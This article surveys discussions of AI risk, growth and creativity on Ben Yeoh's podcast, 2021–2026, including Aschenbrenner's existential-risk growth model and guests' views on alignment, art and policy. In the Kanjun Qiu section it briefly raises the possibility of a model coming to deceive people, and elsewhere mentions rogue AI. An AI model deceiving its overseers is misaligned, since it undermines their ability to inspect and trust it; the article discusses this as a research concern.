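# AI risk, progress and creativity on the podcast Ben Yeoh Chats

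## The podcast and its first conversations about AI, 2021–2022

*Ben Yeoh Chats* is a long-form interview podcast that Ben Yeoh, a London investor and playwright, started in 2021. On Apple Podcasts, Yeoh promises extended conversations with "artists, philosophers, writers, theatre makers, activists, economists" and says that no organisation is behind the show. He publishes transcripts on his website, Then Do Better. His questions draw on his day job, which includes a good deal of analysis of early-stage drug development, as well as his theatre work and the small grants he gives to individuals. He also runs a quick-fire round, taken from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which guests say whether something he names is overrated or underrated.

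The early episodes that touch on AI use terms from two overlapping communities, one around progress studies and metascience and the other around effective altruism (EA). Progress studies is the study of what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to get more of it. Metascience is the study of how people organise and fund science, and how they could do it better. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, which leads them to worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Their worry about AI involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, and alignment, the problem of making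 an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

In June 2021 Yeoh interviewed someone who had written a paper on whether faster progress makes extinction more likely.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner on growth and existential risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner had entered Columbia University at 15 and had just graduated as valedictorian when the episode came out on 23 June 2021. Cowen already knew his work. *Existential risk and growth* (2019), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, had carried the abstract of Aschenbrenner's paper. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*, Aschenbrenner said that Cowen asked readers to put them in touch, then invited him to Washington that same day for a conference of people with grants from Emergent Ventures, Cowen's programme for funding individuals. Cowen gave him a grant too, to make it fair.

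Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describes an economy that makes consumption goods and safety goods. Safety goods are anything that lowers the chance of catastrophe, from laboratory containment to nuclear treaties. Each sector has workers, who produce, and scientists, whose ideas make the workers more productive, and society decides how many people to put where. The rate at which existential catastrophe threatens at time t, the hazard rate, is:

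δₜ = δ̄ · Cₜ^ε · Hₜ^(−β)

C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. The formula uses totals rather than amounts per person because the danger of a nuclear winter depends on how many warheads exist in total.

If both C and H grow tenfold, the hazard changes by a factor of 10^(ε−β). Aschenbrenner calls the difference ε − β the scale effect, a measure of "the fragility of the world". If ε exceeds β by 0.2, the hazard rises by about 58 per cent when the economy grows tenfold without changing its priorities.

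Surviving for good is a demanding test. The chance that civilisation never destroys itself is:

M∞ = exp(−∫₀^∞ δₛ ds)

The chance of lasting forever is above zero only if the risk falls towards zero quickly enough that its total over all future time is finite. A steady risk, however small, adds up to infinity. At one in a thousand per year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is 37 per cent, and the chance of lasting ten thousand is roughly one in 22,000.

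If society keeps fixed shares of its people in the two sectors, both sectors grow at the same rate and the path of the hazard depends on fragility. The hazard falls toward zero when ε is below β, levels off when they are equal and grows without limit when ε is above β. But society can also move people between the sectors. The formula implies that the hazard falls whenever β times the growth rate of safety exceeds ε times the growth rate of consumption, so even a fragile world can become safer if safety grows fast enough relative to consumption.

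In the model, risk can eventually fall because people get richer. Each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before. When that decline is steep enough (when the curvature parameter γ is above 1), the value of staying alive keeps rising relative to the value of consuming more. A second car adds much less than another year in which to drive the first. The share of people that society puts into safety depends on the hazard multiplied by this value of life. Early on, that product is small, so nearly everyone works on consumption and danger builds up. Later it is large, so more people work on safety and the risk can start to fall. The people in the model are impatient and selfish, so this result doesn't depend on anyone caring about distant generations.

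Risk therefore rises and then falls in an inverted U, like the Kuznets curve that economists find in pollution data. Humanity may be near the top of it, in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for much safety. This pattern requires ε to be moderately greater than β. In a less fragile world, risk need not rise at all. If the scale effect is too large and the returns to research diminish too fast, no effort can avert an eventual catastrophe. In the moderate case, faster growth raises risk at first but still improves the odds of survival, because society starts paying for safety sooner.

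A reader in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* found what looks like the formula's weak point. If growth stopped for a thousand years, the formula would keep the hazard constant and the total probability of extinction would keep rising, whereas the reader expected the hazard to drop near zero. They disagree about whether danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it. The paper seems right about nuclear weapons, since the warheads remain after growth stops, but the reader has a point about technologies that are dangerous mainly when they are first introduced.

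Later versions make the paper's case more strongly. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential risk and growth*, argue that acceleration typically lowers the chance of a catastrophe ever happening, partly because it shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology. The newest abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprints in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), states explicitly that if any risky technology already exists, development can reduce risk as well as add to it, and the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive.

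In the interview, Aschenbrenner used the model to challenge Cowen, who had suggested that civilisation might have about 700 years left. As Aschenbrenner reconstructed Cowen's reasoning, technology keeps making weapons cheaper, until one day a nuclear bomb costs $10,000 and somebody crazy enough uses one. Aschenbrenner thought this was hard to reconcile with Cowen's case for growth. If better technology ends the world, slower growth would delay the end, perhaps giving civilisation 1,500 years instead of 700.

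He was not convinced that extinction is unavoidable, and he suggested that radiation monitors on every street corner might stop the cheap bomb. But he set the doomed world aside mainly because of the stakes. There is little future to lose if extinction is certain, but there may be millions of years if it is avoidable, so he thought it made sense to act as if the middling world were the real one. This argument gives a reason to bet on the middling world, but it isn't evidence that people live in it. If they live in the doomed world, faster growth would only bring extinction sooner.

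He was less concerned than Cowen about the exact rate of growth. A century of growth at 1 per cent instead of 2 would delay the future, but he considered that delay trivial compared with extinction. He worried more that growth would stop altogether, as in the Dark Ages, and he thought falling birth rates could cause this.

He also raised two objections to his own paper. The first was that political coordination moves at its own pace, so regulators may not keep up with a faster economy. The model cannot capture this well, because it has a single representative agent who allocates resources between consumption and safety, with no rival governments. The second was that the danger from AI may lie in a one-time transition from a world without advanced AI to one where "suddenly AI determines the future of human civilization". Slower growth might then be better, because people would be "a bit wiser"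 when the transition came. On balance he still leaned towards the paper, because mRNA vaccines had done more against COVID than social distancing had, though he would not have been surprised to be wrong. The vaccine example is weaker than he made it sound, because researchers had time to develop those vaccines after the outbreak began, and an extinction-level event might allow no such time.

### What he said about AI

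The aside about a transition was Aschenbrenner's most far-reaching remark about AI in the interview, and he raised it as an objection to be weighed. When Yeoh asked directly about his top worries, Aschenbrenner put nuclear war first, as an underrated danger. He said AI was underrated by society at large and "probably overrated by the types of people I talked to", meaning effective altruists.

Aschenbrenner summed up this part of the interview as "AI might be less transformative than some think" in *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)*, a short post on his blog. He thought that a language model in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of 2020, could plausibly reach human level in five to ten years. Computers had always handled numbers well, and now they would also handle language and help to draft reports. Yeoh suggested customer service as another use. Aschenbrenner said that this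 would "change everything", with an effect that might be on the scale of the internet, but he doubted that it would cause a break in history, with economic growth suddenly at 20 per cent a year.

So Aschenbrenner's timelines were short, but he expected modest consequences, a combination that has since become unusual. Yeoh inferred from this that AI probably would not raise existential risk, since the internet had not. Aschenbrenner did not fully agree. His median scenario was human-level language models, "the next set of tools that people have", but he stressed his uncertainty, acknowledged that superhuman intelligence might follow, and kept AI among the top things to worry about.

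Aschenbrenner then turned to birth rates. He argued that new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more researchers, which a shrinking population cannot supply. The economist Chad Jones calls the outcome an "Empty Planet", with fewer people and a stagnant economy. Aschenbrenner and Yeoh discussed baby bonuses, carbon taxes paid out to parents, and Mormonism, but neither asked whether machines could do some of the research instead.

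Three years later, that was close to the centre of his thinking. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI and worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to align AI systems more capable than people. After leaving, he discussed all this at length with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and launched an investment firm focused on AGI. His 165-page essay series "Situational Awareness" made him one of the best-known forecasters of AGI. Marginal Revolution linked to it in June 2024 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters*. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the blogger thezvi summarised its premise as straight lines on graphs continuing to AGI and then superintelligence, by way of a "drop in AI researcher".

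The podcast's description of the 2021 episode also changed. Metacast, a podcast app, has a copy of the original listing, *Leopold Aschenbrenner on existential risk, German Culture, Valedictorian efficiency* (2021). Its title doesn't mention AI. The notes mention nuclear war, biological warfare, climate change and the birth rate, and AI appears only in the chapter list, as "View on emergent AI risk". That chapter takes up about a minute and a half of a recording that lasts an hour and 48 minutes and spends much more time on Germany. By 2026, Yeoh's podcast page listed the episode first among its recommendations and described it as being about "AI and existential risk", presumably because of the guest's later career.

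### Michael Nielsen, two weeks before ChatGPT

AI was again a side topic in the episode of 15 November 2022, a fortnight before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Michael Nielsen*, Yeoh (2022) talked to Nielsen, a scientist who had helped to pioneer quantum computing and had just finished a long essay on metascience with Kanjun Qiu. They mostly discussed why funders who say they want risky research keep funding safe research. Nielsen cited a report in which the European Research Council boasted of high-risk work but also rated about 80 per cent of its projects as highly successful.

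He made the same complaint about AI safety. Effective altruists who fund research, he argued, prefer goals that are big and easy to describe, and AI safety is their favourite, "a big scary monster". Important work often starts without such a goal. Alan Turing, for example, was trying to solve a problem in logic and had no idea he was founding an industry. Earlier in the episode, Nielsen had given a similar example from modern AI. Deep learning took off with the help of graphics chips that companies had built for video games, and the few people who knew both neural networks and graphics programming had a head start that no funder could have planned.

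This is a limited argument about AI safety. It shows that good research can begin without a clear goal, but research with clear goals may also be worth funding. Nielsen spoke warmly of "focused research organizations", teams that get a fixed budget and a checklist of tools to build. He also didn't claim that the danger is small. When Yeoh asked him whether "rogue AI risk" was overrated or underrated, he answered "I have no idea", and Yeoh moved on.

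They spent longer on art. Programs that turn a written prompt into a picture had reached a wide public only that year, and Yeoh said he worried about them less than other people did. Drawing on theatre, he argued that a play is hardly a play without an audience, and that part of any artwork's value lies in what its audience brings to it. Nielsen was concerned about ownership, because anyone can buy paints, but an artist who depends on a company's model makes that company an intermediary. He also distrusted most of the debate because the loudest participants were investors who hoped to own the technology and people afraid of losing their jobs to it.

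Nielsen wanted to know whether AI art would produce a Picasso, someone who finds a new way of seeing. He was cautiously optimistic, but he doubted that artists would have enough time to master the tools. He cited the musician Brian Eno's remark that people took centuries to discover what a grand piano could do, while inventors now produce equally rich instruments every day that nobody will ever master. A friend of Nielsen's who both dances and programs had been dancing for 28 years and felt that she was just getting the hang of it; it irritated her that programmers thought themselves masters after five. Nielsen said that if AI systems keep changing so fast, perhaps no artist will get good enough at any of them to find out what it can do. Yeoh could see a good side to that, since there would always be something left to explore.

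## Questions about AI after ChatGPT, 2023–2024

Two months after the Nielsen episode, Yeoh interviewed Kanjun Qiu, Nielsen's co-author on the metascience essay, who was running the AI research company Generally Intelligent. The episode came out on 17 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT, and Yeoh asked about the chatbot first. In *Kanjun Qiu*, Yeoh (2023) said it had major flaws but could also produce amazing writing and code.

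Qiu said that people in the field had roughly known something like ChatGPT was coming, but she was struck by its interface. Earlier models had left people to write free-form prompts, and once OpenAI offered a chat window instead, huge numbers of people found more creative uses for them. She thought AI needed its own Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that pioneered windows and icons for personal computers, to find ways of getting more out of existing models.

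When Yeoh asked what the person in the street most misunderstood, she picked the word "understand". When people say that somebody understands something, they picture a mental process like their own. Models have no such process, so critics who call them merely statistical are right in a sense. But she thought it foolish to conclude that models therefore can't do what people do. A pocket calculator gets sums right without adding the way a child does. She also disagreed with the view that general intelligence was already solved, though she believed it was only a few research results away.

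Her company wanted to build general-purpose agents and to predict their behaviour before training them, based on the data, the size and type of the model, and the training procedure. She compared this to bridges and nuclear power plants, which are dangerous but which engineers have made safe because they understand how they work. This is a demanding standard, because engineers can calculate the load that will break a bridge before anyone drives over it, while AI developers have mostly had to train a model and then test it to find out what it can do.

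Yeoh remarked that ordinary people don't generally think about alignment, and asked whether rogue AI was a small but real risk or an overstated one. Qiu replied that the risk is that nobody knows. Neural networks are complex systems, and the interactions between the parts of such systems produce emergent behaviour that nobody designed. She couldn't rule out that a model might come to deceive people, and she wanted researchers to set up experiments that would show how likely it was. If she was right to worry about deception, neural networks will be harder to certify than her comparison with bridges implies, because a bridge can't deceive its inspector.

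### Trauma as overfitting

Yeoh guessed that science understands perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the brain and wondered whether neural networks had taught anyone anything about it. He was curious about EMDR, a trauma therapy that uses side-to-side eye movements. It does well in trials for some patients, but nobody quite knows why.

Qiu theorised that trauma is overfitting. A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Suppose a program learns to predict house prices from ten sales, and the two most expensive houses happen to have red doors. It may fit all ten sales perfectly by treating red doors as valuable, and then misprice the eleventh house. Similarly, a soldier's habit of jumping at every noise suits a war but not life at home. Qiu had moved from China alone at six to join her parents, and she traced some of her own odd behaviour to fears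 that were no longer useful.

She admitted that she was "abusing some terms". The soldier's problem is closer to distribution shift, the machine-learning term for when a model learns its environment correctly and the environment then changes.

If trauma is overfitting, then therapy is retraining. Qiu divided this retraining into three steps: reach the old memory, give it new data from present life, and update it. In cognitive behavioural therapy, patients consider how a belief harms them, which supplies new data but seldom reaches the deepest fears. Internal Family Systems, in which patients talk to different parts of themselves, reaches those fears but can leave an adult agreeing with a part that thinks like a frightened three-year-old. She rated EMDR well on all three steps, as long as the therapist brings in the present. When a treatment fails, a therapist can check which step went wrong.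 This is a fairly loose hypothesis, since her evidence came largely from experimenting on herself and trying EMDR on other people.

Yeoh joked that Qiu might not get to AGI but had solved the therapy problem. Qiu answered that the two were connected, because part of AI safety is deciding which values to align AI to, and that requires understanding people. Her theory that many human fears are left over from childhood makes this task look harder. If she is right, an AI that copies what people say and do will copy those fears too, and somebody will have to decide which of a person's values to keep.

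### Economies, votes and pies

Late in the episode Qiu said that people who focused on ChatGPT's flaws were missing how fast the field was moving. Qiu called the chatbot "just the tip of the iceberg", even of the research already done. Yeoh agreed and pointed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had learned to predict how proteins fold. To someone who had studied the subject 10 or 20 years earlier, he said, this was "a form of magic". He thought biologists might start to see the mechanisms behind results they had been able to establish only by controlled trials.

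Qiu wanted something similar for societies. Automation interested her less than an AI that could talk with everyone in an institution or an economy at once and build a model of how it works, which people could then open up and study. She said instruments can measure the weather, but a model of an economy has to include people and what they say to one another. She also described democracy as an algorithm with terrible inputs, since each person supplies little more than a yes or a no. AI might let people express much more. All this depends on being able to read what a neural network has learned, which her company also needed for safety. Such a system would also give whoever ran it an extraordinary view of everyone else, a problem that neither of them raised.

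AI's speed also made her think that capitalism, which she liked, might need augmenting. She credited Nielsen with the idea that a good system aligns what is true and good with power. She thought capitalism does this moderately well but leaves out beauty, and that more intelligence might make a better system possible.

Yeoh worried about how wealth would be distributed. Nineteenth-century thinkers, as he read them, expected that creating wealth would be hard and sharing it would be easy. The reverse happened, and he expected AI to make societies richer again without making them better at sharing. Qiu said the problem would matter especially once companies deployed AI widely. She cited a study which found that an estate tax of 95 or 100 per cent would remove much of the inequality, because inherited fortunes grow faster than anyone starting from zero can earn.

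### Art, hobbies and robots

Yeoh had told Nielsen that an audience supplies part of a play's value, and he developed the idea with Qiu. He said Shakespeare is arguably greater now than in his own time because later artists have made so much more of the plays. Qiu offered a thought experiment from her co-founder, Josh, in which the descendants of humans live around another star 100,000 years from now. In one version they know nothing of their origins, and in another a merchant can point across the night sky towards Earth. The merchant's life seemed to Qiu to have more meaning, though she couldn't explain why. Yeoh said this was why some of the fears about AI art didn't trouble him much, since people bring meaning to a work from its history, time and place. Qiu went further, ranking AI with fire and electricity among the greatest tools for unlocking human creativity.

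Yeoh's argument is a better defence of art than of artists' livelihoods. If viewers supply much of the meaning, they may be able to supply it to a machine-made picture too, and the painter still loses the commission.

Two months later, in *Patrick House*, Yeoh (2023) heard a less cheerful view from a neuroscientist and writer who used to play the board game Go about once a day. House gave it up after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best professionals. He had believed that good play required a sense of beauty, but AlphaGo won without one. He feared losing jobs to AI less than "AI ruining all of our hobbies", and he thought ChatGPT had begun to do this to writing.

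Yeoh replied that he had once spent hundreds of hours in photographic darkrooms, and that after first trying a digital camera he took no pictures for months, perhaps years. Eventually he learned to enjoy a different side of photography. House thought performance was safer than Go. An engineer who makes robot dancers had told him that a robot can easily stand on pointe for as long as its designer likes. Audiences applaud a ballerina for doing so because they know about the pain and the decades of practice.

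Yeoh said he probably wouldn't write a play for an audience of robots unless House paid him a million dollars. He explained that a playwright learns a lot when people laugh in the wrong place, which robots would never do. His assumption that robots would always laugh correctly was odd, since he had complained of ChatGPT's major flaws shortly before.

House then raised a worse fear. Good human editors had taught him to hear their objections in his head as he wrote. After ten years with a robot editor, he would hear the robot and have no way to remove it. "Then humanity's just over," he said. Yeoh saw some truth in this, since dogs train their owners to hand out treats, but he thought quirky work would survive. He gave the example of the poet Charles Reznikoff, whom perhaps a few thousand people have ever read. House's second fear is harder to dismiss than his first because a writer might never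 notice the change, while someone who gives up Go at least knows what they have lost.

### Doubts about existential risk

Yeoh's overrated/underrated round with Qiu covered having agency, city planning, innovation agencies, high-frequency trading and diversity in technology, but not AI. When Qiu called agency underrated in most of the world and slightly overrated among rationalists, Yeoh said existential risk was similar. He said longtermists overrate it, probably because everyone else underrates it, and the right view is somewhere in between. Aschenbrenner had said something close to this about AI in 2021.

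His larger complaint was that effective altruists give so little weight to art. He blamed their reliance on expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For example, a bet might have a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Each round multiplies expected value by 1.02, so someone maximising expected value would play every time. After ten rounds, expected value is up by about 22 per cent, but the chance that the world still exists is about one in 840.

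Art raises a separate difficulty because nobody can put a number on its value. Yeoh told the story of a white Texan lawyer who took up civil rights after hearing Louis Armstrong play. Qiu said she used to think people could just add art to the calculation, but running a research laboratory, where she could measure almost nothing, had made her doubt it. They had a good case against relying on the formula alone. But donors still have to choose what to fund, and that case doesn't show that art deserves more money than malaria nets.

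In the House episode, Yeoh tried out an argument he had heard from Cowen and others that consciousness evolved, that language models have nothing like that history, and that a rogue AI with a mind of its own is therefore far-fetched. He added that nuclear weapons are dangerous enough in human hands. He said he wasn't certain about the argument. House thought it obvious that language models aren't sentient, and answered with the story about Go.

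The argument assumes that an AI would need to be conscious to be dangerous. Qiu's worry about deception didn't depend on consciousness, and House's own doctoral research suggests that harm doesn't require it. He studied a single-celled parasite that, as far as anyone knows, has no mind, but seems to make infected rats approach cats. The cats eat the rats, which allows the parasite to reproduce.

AI came up more briefly that July. In *David Edmonds*, Yeoh (2023) talked to the biographer of Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose work on future people influenced effective altruism. Edmonds recounted how leaders of the movement asked Parfit to sign a pledge to give away 10 per cent of his income. Parfit wanted the pledge to allow gifts that would help future people as well as today's poor. Edmonds thinks longtermism began with that change, which led the movement to pandemics and AI. He also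 agreed with Parfit that a future life counts as much as a present one, and that the only good moral reason to discount it is uncertainty about whether one can save it. On that view, a sceptic about AI safety needs to argue that the danger is unlikely or that today's work won't reduce it.

### Ruth Chang on hard choices

In August 2024 the philosopher Ruth Chang, Professor of Jurisprudence at Oxford, gave Yeoh a more technical answer about alignment. She thinks people go wrong when they assume that one option must be better than, worse than or exactly equal to another. In *Ruth Chang* (Yeoh, 2024), she describes a fourth possibility, which she calls being "on a par". Two careers can be valuable in such different ways that neither is better overall, yet they aren't equal. If law and philosophy were exactly equal for someone, an extra £100 a year for law would decide the matter, but for most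 people torn between them it wouldn't. Chang argues that in such cases the reasons have run out, and that a person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it.

Chang said AI systems have no room for hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two are not equal. This is easiest to see in a system that scores its options with numbers, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Yeoh had given her a dilemma from Britain's health service, where saving a premature baby might cost $500,000 to $1 million and treating a diabetic $20,000 to $40,000. Chang wanted a machine facing that dilemma to recognise it as a hard choice and flag it. A hospital committee would then commit to one option, such as saving the babies, and the machine would adjust its algorithm just enough to make that the right answer. She concluded that such machines can never be fully autonomous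 and that developers should build small ones for particular kinds of decision.

The other mistake Chang identified was the use of proxies. An employer who wants the best candidate, for example, may tell a system to find CVs that resemble those of past hires, which is a different goal. Chang said that AI could not align with human values until designers corrected both mistakes, and she had recruited the philosopher Kit Fine to help express her proposals mathematically. She gave a talk on the same two mistakes at Oxford in February 2025, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. A year later, *Ruth Chang* (2026), in the student newspaper Cherwell, quoted her as still calling the recognition of hard cases "a necessary fix".

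The criticism of proxies is widely accepted, but Chang's claim about hard choices is more contentious. If two options are on a par, a machine that picks one of them hasn't picked the worse one. People do lose the chance to commit themselves, which matters enormously on Chang's view of agency but much less to someone who cares only about outcomes. A machine would also have to distinguish hard choices from choices it merely lacks information about. And because Chang believes hard choices are everywhere, the committee would have many to consider.

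In the quick-fire round Yeoh asked whether people overrate existential risks, this time naming rogue AGI alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Chang called the subject "very sexy, but it's way off" and preferred to work on immediate problems. Yeoh said that a thousand or a million years did seem rather far away. Longtermists count the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe that far ahead, but many of them fear the catastrophe itself could come within decades.

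### AI as industrial policy

Most of the show was still about subjects other than AI. Of the 22 episodes that Yeoh released between February 2023 and the end of 2024, only one had AI in its title. The others covered topics such as crime, Chinese cooking and UFOs. His short notes on the writers Henry Oliver (April 2024) and Julian Gough (September 2024) mention late bloomers, the poem at the end of Minecraft and the evolution of the universe, but not AI. The notes are too brief to show whether it came up.

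The exception was the episode of 18 October 2024 with Julia Garayo Willemyns, co-director of the think tank UK Day One. She had previously worked on innovation policy at Schmidt Futures, according to Progress Ireland's *Julia Garayo Willemyns*. On Then Do Better, she argues that Britain was discussing AI ethics, existential risk and better public services while neglecting AI's effects on its economy and national security. Services produce most of the country's income, and under even a moderate forecast of AI's abilities, it would automate many service jobs.

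Yeoh invited her to pitch for anything from £50 million to £5 billion. She wanted supercomputers for academics and start-ups, easier rules for building data centres, and a national data library that might charge large AI companies for access, perhaps in shares. She didn't want a new institution, but she did propose a small office to find exceptional young people, such as winners of mathematics Olympiads, and bring them to British universities on fellowships.

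Yeoh asked Willemyns about AI risk in terms of speed. He said one group worries about doom and thinks AI is moving too fast, while others think it is moving too slowly, because China or Russia might get ahead or because AI could help with problems like climate change. Willemyns was partly convinced by the case for slowing down. She favoured policies that would be worthwhile even if AI turned out like fusion power, always 20 years away. Those policies don't help if AI succeeds too quickly, since more computing power and talent could then add to the danger.

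Yeoh leaned towards seeing AI as an enabler. As an illustration, he supposed that the world had a 30 per cent chance of reaching net zero emissions and that good use of AI raised it to 50 per cent. He thought a gain that large would probably offset some of the worries about AI. This is the sort of expected-value reasoning he had criticised in conversation with Qiu, and whether it works depends on how bad the worst outcome is.

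In the quick-fire round, Willemyns, who can't drive and never wants to learn, said he thought people rated self-driving cars about right. Yeoh thought they had become underrated because everyone had stopped talking about them once they worked. He added that people forgive human drivers more readily than computers, so the cars have to be better than the average person. Willemyns expected everyone to get used to them, as they had with televisions and mobile phones, and Yeoh suggested the same might happen with AI.

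## AI in conversations on consciousness, climate, philanthropy and culture, 2025–2026

Rebecca Lowe, a political philosopher who was writing a book about freedom in the best possible society, was worried about getting used to a technology. Yeoh (2025) published their conversation, *Rebecca Lowe*, on 28 February with an AI-assisted transcript. Over the next fourteen months, AI came up in interviews about subjects as different as climate change and opera, usually because Yeoh raised it.

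Lowe's example was the artificial womb, a machine that could carry a fetus to term. She said on Then Do Better that she expects it to bring large benefits. Women would avoid the dangers of childbirth and the time out of work, and a baby's health would no longer depend on whether its mother smoked. But she thinks new abilities create new obligations, so once a machine can save fetuses of eight or ten weeks, people will start saving them. Some women will then want to use the machine by choice, and the health service will have to decide whether taxpayers should pay. Lowe wants to work out the ethics before then, because people tend to justify whatever is already happening.

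Yeoh had asked whether the same thinking applied to AI soldiers. Lowe answered only about artificial wombs, but Yeoh agreed that society was a little behind the technology in both AI and health. Lowe's example shows how hard it is to plan ahead. She admitted that nobody knows how growing inside a machine would affect a fetus psychologically, and nobody can find out until some babies have done it. AI is similar, so rules written very early may address the wrong danger.

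Yeoh also asked Lowe whether ChatGPT was a good philosopher. She said it was, at least for people willing to do the philosophical work, and that the expensive version was easily worth about $200. Yeoh uses it to find out what the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer would probably say about a question, then argues angrily with it in a way he couldn't with Singer in person.

Yeoh and Lowe both say please and thank you to the chatbot. Yeoh suspected he gets better answers that way. Lowe doubted that the chatbot has moral status (that anyone could wrong it), but she had once bullied it to find out whether it was a consequentialist, and "felt morally dirty afterwards". Her reason was that people owe it to themselves to practise being good. Yeoh agreed, and compared bullying the chatbot to bashing up a toy in private.

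Lowe could have made a stronger argument. Earlier in the episode she had said that lab-grown steak disrespects cows the way a video game about beating women disrespects women, even though no real cow or woman is harmed. Chatbots imitate people, so by this reasoning abusing one would disrespect people whether or not the chatbot has a mind.

Samir Varma, a physicist and investor, came on the show that April. Topics listed for the episode include free will, emotions and chaos theory, and AI is mentioned in the subtitle of Varma's book on determinism, but Yeoh's listing has no account of his arguments. A month earlier, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *We Created AI. Why Don't We Understand It?* (2025), Varma had discussed whether AIs could have free will, emotions or consciousness. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of physics fix everything that happens.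 Determinists who believe that people have free will can't deny it to a computer just because it follows rules.

### Radiologists and first impressions

Deena Mousa's more practical problem was how soon to give people a technology that still makes mistakes. Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) describes her as a researcher and grantmaker on the team that decides which causes to fund. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a large philanthropic funder. Mousa is also a freelance journalist and had written an essay on why AI hadn't replaced radiologists.

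In *Deena Mousa*, Yeoh (2026) remarked that AI reads scans very well but there still aren't enough radiologists. Mousa blamed the way people use benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. A model does well on a test related to a job, and somebody concludes that it can replace, say, 87 per cent of the people who do that job. But the test leaves out how those people spend their time and the rare cases that they most need to get right.

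Mousa's essay was about rich countries. In poor ones, she said, the question is "whether you can access a radiologist at all". A London hospital whose radiologists miss one tumour in ten should reject a program that misses one in five, but the same program could help a district with no radiologist, where nearly all tumours may be missed. Mousa was excited about AI mainly because poor countries are short of trained people, from doctors to civil servants, and even saving a doctor a few seconds per patient would help.

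Yeoh took this to mean moving "quite fast" and hoping not to break anything. Mousa was more cautious. She argued that if models will be much better in one to three years, a bad system introduced now could destroy people's trust before the good one arrives. In some countries, she said, most people come across AI mainly through scam messages on WhatsApp. Yeoh hadn't thought of this. "It's very hard to recover from a bad first date," he said, adding that some decisions can't be reversed. Her point about trust is a good one, but waiting also does harm, because patients without a radiologist go undiagnosed in the meantime. Mousa didn't say how to weigh that harm against the risk of losing trust.

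She also worried about "AI washing". If funders like her own employer announce that they want AI projects, charities already doing good work will feel they have to add AI where it achieves little.

In the overrated/underrated round, Mousa said she wished AI existential risk were "more evenly rated". It can seem like the only thing happening in the San Francisco Bay Area, but it barely comes up in many other parts of the country. She thought universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was slightly overrated for today's labour market but perhaps underrated as a response to AI taking jobs. Yeoh mentioned an Irish plan to pay a basic income to a few thousand artists and suggested, not very seriously, that it might make up for AI companies using artists' work without permission.

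### Hannah Ritchie on energy, and Yeoh on the two tails

Hannah Ritchie, who writes about climate data, returned to the show in October 2025 to discuss her book of 50 questions and answers about climate change. The first draft had no question about AI's energy use because there was almost no data, so she would have had nothing useful to say. When Yeoh asked what a 51st question would be, she said she would rather rewrite the one on AI, since her view of it changes faster than her view of anything else in the book.

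The data had improved by then, and on Then Do Better Ritchie said that people vastly overestimate how much energy chatbots use. Someone who asks ChatGPT a hundred questions a day adds only a tiny fraction to their energy use and carbon emissions. Yeoh, going from memory, said that eating a steak was 10 to 100 times worse. Ritchie's claim about one person typing questions doesn't show that data centres are easy to supply, because a small amount of electricity per user can still add up to more than a local grid can deliver.

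Yeoh told her there was "a little bit too much focus on AI risk", though he acknowledged that the risk takes many forms, including privacy and existential risk. He was more interested in what AI might make possible, such as Nvidia's climate models and Google's work on protein folding. Earlier he had put this in an investor's terms. He thought that people worry about the left tail of possible outcomes, where the rare disasters are, and neglect the rare windfalls in the right tail, which may be bigger. His examples were AI and obesity treatment, because people would have dismissed today's versions of both as fantasy 20 years ago.

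He is probably right that people find it harder to imagine good surprises than bad ones. But extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are only comparable if people can recover from the bad ones. Unlike an investor who loses money, humanity could not try again after extinction, and Aschenbrenner had considered a century of slower growth trivial compared with extinction.

### Dan Wang on utopia, hell and building permits

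In *Dan Wang*, released on 21 April 2026, Yeoh (2026) interviewed Dan Wang, who lives in California and wrote *Breakneck*, a bestselling book about China and America. They talked about humour, censorship and Chinese food for about 19 minutes before Yeoh said he had to mention AI, "which is all over everything". He complained that people in Silicon Valley, or perhaps Americans in general, talk about AI either destroying jobs and everything else or solving everything from climate change to poverty. He heard little about outcomes between these extremes or about economic bottlenecks, and he wondered whether central planners might have an edge because they can organise the energy supply.

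Wang found it strange too. He said Californian discussions of AI have "quasi-religious tones", with the technology leading either to utopia or to a hell where machines torture human minds for eternity. He would be happy with something less dramatic, such as total factor productivity growing by 5 per cent a year for a very long time. Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that more workers and equipment can't explain, so it roughly measures how much better an economy gets at using what it has.

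Wang's middle road would still mean extraordinary growth. At 5 per cent a year, productivity doubles in about 14 years and grows more than elevenfold in 50. At 1 per cent, closer to the recent rate in rich countries, doubling takes 70 years. AI that could sustain Wang's rate would have to be very capable, probably enough to raise many of the worries about control that he finds overheated. Fast growth and catastrophe are also compatible, since one could follow the other. In Aschenbrenner's model, the danger rises because consumption grows.

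Wang also complained that the phrase "AI safety" leaves out tangible problems that people could try to solve, and that "instead, we can only talk about the antichrist". In California, he said, the phrase means stopping "the machine God from torturing us for eternity". He wanted people to work on an information system filling up with slop (low-quality machine-made content) and more hostile propaganda. He also worried about what AI might be doing to teenagers.

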